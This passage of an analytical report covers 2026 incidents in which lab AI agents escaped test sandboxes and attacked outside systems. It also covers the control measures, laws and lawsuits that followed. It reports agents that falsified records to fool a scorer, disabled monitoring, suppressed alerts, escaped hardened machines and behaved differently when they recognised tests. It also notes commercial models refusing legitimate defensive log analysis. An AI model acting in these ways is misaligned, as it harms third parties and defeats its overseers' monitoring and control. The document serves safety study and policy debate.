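Released models also appear to stay on task much better. The products' standing instructions help, and few customers give the models impossible hacking problems and days of computing time. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use. But the wide search behind its count of four incidents covered evaluations, training environments and agents' logs. Anthropic does not list customers' sessions among its sources, so the absence of known cases among customers is weaker evidence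 than it seems that released models stay on task.

Even if Anthropic's July attack rate fell by OpenAI's figure of a hundredfold, 100 million runs would still produce about 43 attacks. Ordinary customers' runs should be far safer than hacking tests, so this doesn't estimate how often products carry out attacks.

Developers still cannot reliably keep agents on task inside the lab. In Anthropic's recreated exercises, its newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do better than Mythos 5 but still cause harm in some runs. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, they caused harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They may have had good reasons to conclude this, or they may have made the same convenient assumption that Mythos 5 made on the real internet.

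None of this covers deliberate misuse. A product that follows its instructions perfectly can still do harm if a criminal writes them. The hacker behind September's attacks on more than 1,200 websites used Claude Code, presumably with its safeguards on. Labs can therefore be good at preventing accidents by their released agents but much worse at stopping customers from misusing them.

Labs can probably monitor their products better than they could monitor their own experiments last summer. OpenAI had mainly monitored the written reasoning of models that its staff used for programming, and had given less attention to research runs such as the ExploitGym tests. It now aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. That would largely close this gap, but Anthropic's missed case shows that a monitor can read all of a model's reasoning and still reach the wrong conclusion.

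A lab can cut off a customer's access or withdraw a closed product because the model runs on machines that the lab controls or rents. OpenAI had difficulty stopping its internal research models, even though that should be just as easy. Its security tool raised the decisive alert on 19 July, and OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down every version it wanted to stop. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the whole family, but it then found one more version, which had little traffic and may have been doing nothing wrong. It shut that version down on 29 July.

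Stopping agents doesn't undo what they have done, either. On 19 July a different model regained administrator access with a key that earlier agents had left behind. A lab that shuts down a misbehaving agent also has to find the passwords, accounts and programs the agent left on other people's machines.

Outsiders can check some of a lab's claims about a released product by testing it, but they have almost no way to examine an unreleased model unless the lab gives them access. OpenAI did not publish its account of the May and June warnings until August. Moody writes that OpenAI also seems to have known for "many months" that its agents had taken over the German wiki. "Many months" is probably an overstatement, since the case became public within four months, but even a delay of several weeks would have left the wiki's operator without an explanation.

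Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The terms give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the attacks and allow employees to share confidential information. These terms are better than those OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues, but Anthropic chose to offer them, and another lab with a worse record could decline to do so.

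## Which control measures exist, and which are missing?

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced most of the measures that might have stopped the summer's attacks. They had sealed off more of their tests, extended their monitoring and made it easier to stop a run. Most of these measures are only months old, so there is little evidence of how well they work beyond the labs' own reports. Training remains the least dependable measure, because nobody can yet train a model to reliably stay within its task.

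### Training models to stay within bounds

Labs look for training tasks that reward cheating and repair them, and they also reward models for respecting limits.

Anthropic had begun this work well before July. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10 per cent of the tasks for faults and put them back only after fixing them. Some flawed tasks still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

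Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks to see how they would affect it. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe. This is good evidence that training on faulty tasks can cause attacks, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's real models, which train on a few faulty tasks among many sound ones.

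OpenAI now introduces examples of safe agent behaviour earlier in training. It also trains models to resist manipulation through unofficial message channels and sets thresholds of misbehaviour at which staff must intervene in a training run.

OpenAI tested its models with a trap based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks, along with a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 per cent of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks properly. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get round a reviewing model's refusal to allow a risky action.

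OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, but Astra behaved worse than Sol in AISI's simulated challenges, perhaps because it usually noticed that the tool results were made up. OpenAI's trap was also a simulation, so Astra may have behaved well there because it recognised a test. Neither result reliably shows how Astra would behave on a real network.

Progress with one model doesn't guarantee progress with the next. In September, Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests.

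### Telling the agent where its task ends

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules that Anthropic says it also follows. Each prompt must list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Testers should phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

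If a tester leaves the network open by accident, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false, and a model that believes the claim may conclude that every website it reaches is fake.

Clear limits take almost no effort to set, but they mainly help when agents misunderstand what is in scope. They are less effective against agents that knowingly ignore them, as OpenAI's did in July and Mythos 5 sometimes did in AISI's replays.

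Testers must also confirm that each challenge has a solution, since agents often attack other systems after getting stuck. This is easy for exercises built around a known solution, but much harder for tests based on flaws in real software, because repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible. If OpenAI dropped all 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved, it might lose the tasks that would reveal a dangerous new ability.

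Anthropic's August rules do not require testers to give the model a way to quit. The company's later replays suggest that this would help, at least if the model learns early enough that it may stop. But a model might then quit tasks it could have solved, which would make it look less capable than it is.

### Isolation in independent layers

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A second layer helps a great deal, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two barriers each stop 99 agents out of 100 and fail independently, one agent in 10,000 gets past both, compared with one in 100 if the same flaw opens both. Artifactory was a shared weakness because it gave OpenAI's agents a route to both the internet and one another.

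OpenAI removed Artifactory from the part of its research environment where agents run. Under its August plan, high-risk code must run in virtual machines that separate it from the host computer. Network controls surround each sandbox, and an independent set protects the wider group of machines. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

High-risk agents are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system. If their work requires web pages, they can use only a service that supplies stored copies. Other research agents can get permission to fetch live pages. This is a sensible compromise, but the web-fetching service needs close attention because agents used it to get online in May.

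OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an offline environment for training and testing. OpenAI had its strongest models attack this environment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses in a drill than for Hugging Face to find them in its logs. But the drill also shows that current models can get past hardened barriers, and OpenAI will have to repeat the drill with each stronger model.

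Anthropic has moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and uses unreleased models to look for ways to escape it. Its rules for outside testers require a sandbox without internet access by default, and testers must verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. This check works only if the model really tries to escape and reports honestly.

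When a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that strays from its task. Monitoring then has to provide much of the protection that isolation otherwise would.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of 150 product engineers to security as one of Anthropic's new measures. According to Anthropic, the wider security effort began in April, and most teams had met its goals by early summer. The transfer was therefore largely over before anyone knew about the attacks. The effort strengthened Anthropic's own systems but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

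### Monitoring actions and written reasoning

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

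Looking at the full sequence of actions matters because steps that seem harmless individually can add up to an attack. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model that escaped its sandbox had already led it to conclude in July that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough.

OpenAI's monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools, and every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors, which adds about $20 to every $100 spent on running the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company has not said what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overall cost is unknown.

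Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its review of transcripts after the fact to most other uses of its frontier agents inside the company.

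False alarms are a serious problem for any such system because attacks are rare. At Anthropic's July rate, 100,000 runs would include about four attacks. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other runs would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so even if it caught all four attacks, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. OpenAI's later stages should filter out many false alarms, but each stage may also discard a real attack.

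Models' written reasoning is useful evidence only while it reflects their actual thinking. Training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning may teach a model to hide its plans. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and it changed its software to make a repeat less likely. It also adapted the classifier it uses during training so that models would have less incentive to evade it.

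AISI reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### The power to halt a run

Under OpenAI's August plan, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

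The new rule reverses the burden of proof, so the responders in June would have needed a good reason to let the ExploitGym run continue. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the decisive alert would have come about five hours before staff began stopping the runs.

An hour to respond can still be too long. If the malicious upload to Hugging Face had been the first warning sign, staff who used the full hour would have acted about half an hour after the stolen production credentials reached the message board.

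In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to stop evaluations across the company, which it has since built. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research run in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, the models stop too. In July, OpenAI needed ten days to find every version of a research model it wanted to shut down. A complete register of runs should also prevent such delays.

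The 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to act, so they don't include the time spent noticing a problem or arguing about it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that another OpenAI agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox. It ran for 2.5 hours, more than twice as long as the two 30-minute limits would allow.

Automation can speed up the decision to stop a model's work. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations when staff don't answer an alert. By November, it had automated the decision in one clear case. Its system stops the work if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic's classifier also ends a task without waiting for a person.

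Automatic stops are harder to justify when the evidence is ambiguous, because they also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned customers that the monitor on the released version of Astra might cause such interruptions, particularly during long tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. This keeps honest users from losing their work, but an impatient user may approve the action without reading it closely. When other companies' software runs the model directly, the task stops.

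### Incident response

OpenAI's August plan adds a procedure for misbehaving models to the company's existing plan for safety incidents, so that early warnings like those in June reach people who can act on them. The procedure will set severity levels, name the teams required at each level, and specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, contact victims and approve a restart.

Authority over restarts is especially important. Someone responsible for both the server and the agents' behaviour might have delayed the restart of 7 July.

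The plan still leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. It provides for contacting affected parties "where appropriate", and the host of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents misused said the company had not contacted him. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes incident response and disclosure in its overview of safeguards. But a written procedure is only weak evidence that staff will follow it under pressure. An unannounced drill with a staged attack would test whether they pause an expensive run.

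Anthropic's August account focuses on prevention and detection and does not describe a comparable chain of command. Anthropic did act quickly in July once it had found the attacks, although it had missed them for months.

### Limits on who may use the strongest cyber models

OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI first gave these abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses more requests, and accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk face even stricter limits.

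Anthropic similarly lets selected partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that protect its general models, such as Claude Fable 5.

These restrictions make misuse harder, but they also hinder defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the restrictions will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' log.

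Restricted access also does little to prevent accidents. The organisations that get access use the models with weaker safeguards, so each one needs good isolation and monitoring. AISI was a trusted tester with expert staff, yet Mythos 5 still attacked third parties from AISI's network. On 31 August, Anthropic was still developing security practices for partners with access to Mythos 5 and promised to publish more soon. OpenAI had promised on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), to give outside testers recommended controls for high-risk work.

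Access limits mainly delay the spread of advanced hacking ability. In a plan for improving cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that frontier hacking ability was "unlikely to remain concentrated" in a few American labs for long. The rapid progress of open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro supports that forecast.

### What the labs paused or withheld

Labs can also stop training or testing a model until their other control measures are strong enough, or decide not to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, which somewhat hindered their own research.

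| Lab | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All cyber evaluations, on 23 July | Resumed by 31 August under new rules |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Most training resumed after several weeks; some tasks were still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
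| OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules, from 7 August | Resumed in stages; a significant part was still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a lab giving up something valuable because of a model's behaviour. The company judged that the model itself wasn't good enough, whereas the other pauses mostly allowed time to repair infrastructure. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment test that can block a model before staff start using it.

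Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's mid-August position that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place. But at the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. The two companies had acted more alike than their public statements suggested.

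OpenAI was also following a rule it had already made. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release the model. OpenAI itself rates the model and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. An internal group of safety leaders recommends the safeguards, but company leadership can reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees the decisions.

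A month after OpenAI restarted its large training run, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still writing the framework in September. If the rule had existed in August, outsiders might have been better able to judge whether OpenAI restarted too soon.

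A lab that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful one. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Anthropic's statement gives no level of risk at which the company would slow down, and support for a future agreement doesn't oblige either company to stop now.

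### Which promises have the labs kept?

OpenAI has delivered several of the largest items in its August plan, including the central halt system, offline training and large-scale attacks on its own sandboxes. Anthropic resumed outside testing only after introducing its new rules. The companies are the main source for nearly all of this, but OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, that outside assessors will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

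The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models carried out most of the known attacks. "In use" means the company reports having introduced the measure, and "promised" means it has announced the measure but has not reported completing it.

| Measure | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing training tasks that reward cheating | In use at both | Some faulty tasks still get through |
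| Clear task limits in test prompts | In use at Anthropic and its outside testers | Some agents knowingly ignore them |
| Checking that test tasks are solvable | In use at Anthropic and its outside testers | Difficult to prove for flaws in real software |
| A way for agents to quit a broken test | Absent from Anthropic's August rules | Might make models look less capable |
| Isolation in independent layers | In use at both | OpenAI's own models found ways out during drills |
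| Live monitoring of high-risk agents | In use at both | False alarms, and reasoning that misleads the monitor |
| Staff must pause a run if they cannot rule out a problem | In use at OpenAI | Up to an hour may pass before they act |
| Automatic halt when an agent unexpectedly gets online | In use at both | Depends on detecting the connection |
| Central system for halting all research runs | In use at OpenAI | Someone must first decide to use it |
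| Response plan with named decision-makers | Promised by OpenAI | No public test of whether staff follow it |
| Security rules for outside testers | In use at Anthropic; promised by OpenAI | Depends on testers applying them every time |
| Security rules for partners using Mythos 5 | Promised by Anthropic | Partners already have access |
| Restricted access to the strongest hacking abilities | In use at both | Open-weight models catch up within months |
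| Alignment test before internal use | In use at OpenAI | The model may recognise the test |
| Safety case before large training runs continue | Promised by OpenAI | OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration |
| Safety group whose advice leadership cannot reject | Absent from OpenAI's 2025 framework | Commercial pressure may influence the decision |
| Agreed rule for when all labs must slow down | Absent | A lab that pauses alone may lose ground to rivals |

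## What do governments require, and who answers for the damage?

Labs adopted most of these control measures by choice. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California required large labs to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let each lab decide what to promise in it. No US law clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in. Whether it has to pay for the damage depends on older rules about hacking, negligence and nuisance, which lawmakers and courts developed with human wrongdoers in mind.

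### What labs have to report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. But according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A lab could therefore comply by making minimal commitments and keeping them.

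The reporting duty is also narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight are among the causes it names.
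- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, so a lab could comply without the public learning of the incident. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

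The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so a lab can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims can't sue under the act. The legislature lists its effective date as 1 January 2027.

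The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Its code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, gives a lab five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

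### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Nobody was hurt, and no one has suggested losses near $1 billion, so only the fourth Californian category could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examines each element of that category and finds all of them uncertain.

They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because little was public at the time. Wijk and colleagues later found stronger evidence of deception, including that agents had falsified parts of their own records and planned to stage solutions that would look legitimate. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and a court might not count that as subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

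The second element is the exemption for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The exemption covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, but OpenAI designed the ExploitGym runs to measure hacking.

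Arnold and Llerena think the last element, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The breach did limited financial damage and was far less serious than an event that kills 50 people.

California officials decided the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and the outside study appeared, so he may not have known about the falsified records. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

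The European rules come closer to covering the breach. The AI Act exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market, which probably excludes the research model behind most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the attacking agents, was already on sale. OpenAI could argue that Sol's part was too small to matter. The Commission could enforce these rules only from 2 August, after the attack.

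| Law | What could make a cyberattack reportable | Deadline | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | Act not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days under the code | Arguably reportable because of GPT-5.6 Sol |

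On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. It said so publicly the next day, sooner than any of the three laws would have required.

A duty to report early warnings might have mattered more. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders learned that agents were using the package server to send messages and reach other systems. If OpenAI had been required to report this, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after they got in. A report wouldn't have stopped the agents by itself, but writing one would have forced OpenAI to tell its managers what its on-call staff already knew.

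A later case fits California's fourth category better than the search for test answers did, because it looks much more like subverting a developer's monitoring. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state would still have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

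### Government access before release

The federal government has focused on the release of new models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", which the government identifies through classified tests. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a company can give the government up to 30 days to assess such a model before sharing it with trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Just Security notes that section 3(c) of the order expressly disclaims any mandate.

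Critics think the framework works as licensing anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. It also reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The government can also put pressure on labs as a large customer and through export controls. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used those controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that this "chaotic" episode might show how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

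The critics have a good case. A lab that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to volunteer. But a licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal, and this one has neither as far as the public can see. Labs may therefore bear much of the burden of licensing while outsiders can't tell what safety standard, if any, the government applies.

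Either way, the review as Fenwick describes it does not cover models that stay inside a lab. The 30-day period comes before a company shares a model with partners, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The unpublished framework could contain further terms on internal use, but it was not finished until weeks after the breach.

The US review doesn't cover open-weight models either. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the review "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families. The review can therefore do little about criminals who use open-weight models.

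### Is it a crime if nobody meant it?

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both prosecutions and civil suits. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to get into another company's systems would be committing a crime under the CFAA, but it is harder to say whether there is a crime when the intruder is an AI agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same doubt about OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases.

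Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the act, and how its case differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than expected and disabled thousands of computers. He had not intended the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only an intent to enter computers without permission, which he had.

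Intent is the most important legal difference between the two cases. OpenAI intended its agents to break into test targets inside a sandbox, and there is no evidence that anyone at the company wanted them to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor could point out that staff let the run continue in June after seeing agents reach off-limits systems. That may have been reckless, but recklessness about what an agent might do is not obviously the same as intentionally accessing someone's computer.

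Schneier also wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, wrote to KQED that if a foreign state had done this on purpose, it would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions. His comparison depends largely on the attack being deliberate. It is still a fair complaint about politics, since few people in Washington might have believed a Chinese company that said the attack was an accident.

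A court ruling on 4 August made the legal position of AI companies safer but less clear. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's site for its users. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the judges also urged caution before extending the act to new technologies.

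That helps a lab whose customer sends an agent somewhere it shouldn't go. It may not help OpenAI with Hugging Face, because OpenAI set the task itself, without a customer, and so might be the user on the court's reasoning. But the cases also differ in that Perplexity's users had asked the agent to go to Amazon, while nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction over shopping and doesn't settle how its reasoning would apply to OpenAI.

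British law may have a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the UK's computer misuse law dates from 1990, long before anyone had such agents in mind. The firm asks whether there should be an offence of releasing, through negligence or recklessness, a system that could do real damage to other people's computers. Such an offence would fit the 2026 cases much better than the existing ones, since the people involved were careless about what their agents could reach but did not want to hurt the victims.

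### What a victim would have to prove

Legal experts cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil suits to allege negligence, which doesn't require proof of intent. The victim would have to show that a lab failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. The experts say foreseeability becomes easier to argue as such incidents become more frequent.

Anthropic could claim, with some justification, that in April it had little warning that its models would attack strangers. OpenAI had a weaker case in July, because its own records contained warnings from May and June. A lab that leaves a hacking test connected to the internet in 2027 will find it much harder to claim it had little warning.

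A victim who proves carelessness may still recover little money. Courts in many US states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and most of Hugging Face's known harm was the cost of investigating, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. A small victim might spend more on lawyers than it could recover. The website operator who spent hours deleting posts by OpenAI's agents would have little reason to sue.

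In the cases from Irregular's test environments, a victim would also have to work out who was responsible, since Irregular and the lab could each blame the other. New York's RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

### The investigations and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general were the first to act, when fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, protect any staff who reported wrongdoing, and stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and privacy laws, among others, but did not identify a specific violation.

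Later that month, Alabama, one of the fifteen, sent OpenAI a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* avoids the problem of criminal intent by accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a claim the state can bring when someone interferes with rights that the public shares. California argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The missed warnings in June support the argument that the attack was foreseeable. Whether OpenAI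 misled people depends on what exactly it promised and how far it fell short.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so more than 50 remain undisclosed. Some of them may be trivial, and a loss of control need not involve an attack on anyone outside OpenAI. But the difference shows that a list built from voluntary disclosures can leave out most incidents.

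California says it can't tell how serious the others were, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this account, telling Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found. Every major lab has indeed found the problem, but that is a weak defence against a claim about OpenAI's own statements and precautions.

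California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, along with restitution and any profits from the disputed practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, but otherwise the court orders matter much more than the penalties.

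Federal authorities have said less publicly. Hugging Face contacted the FBI, and OpenAI says it has been in contact with law enforcement. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail".

### Outside assessors and the three dismissals

Courts are slow, and the reporting laws missed the breach, so much of what outsiders know has come from researchers the labs gave access to. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said in July that a proper inquiry would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce what they did. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack got transcripts and interviews but could not run the research model.

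Both labs have since made longer-term arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

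OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the AI research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with banks overstates METR's power. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings, but METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic wants them there. Still, an assessor who works inside a company for months is likely to see things they would miss on a short visit.

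Assessors also need employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

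The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

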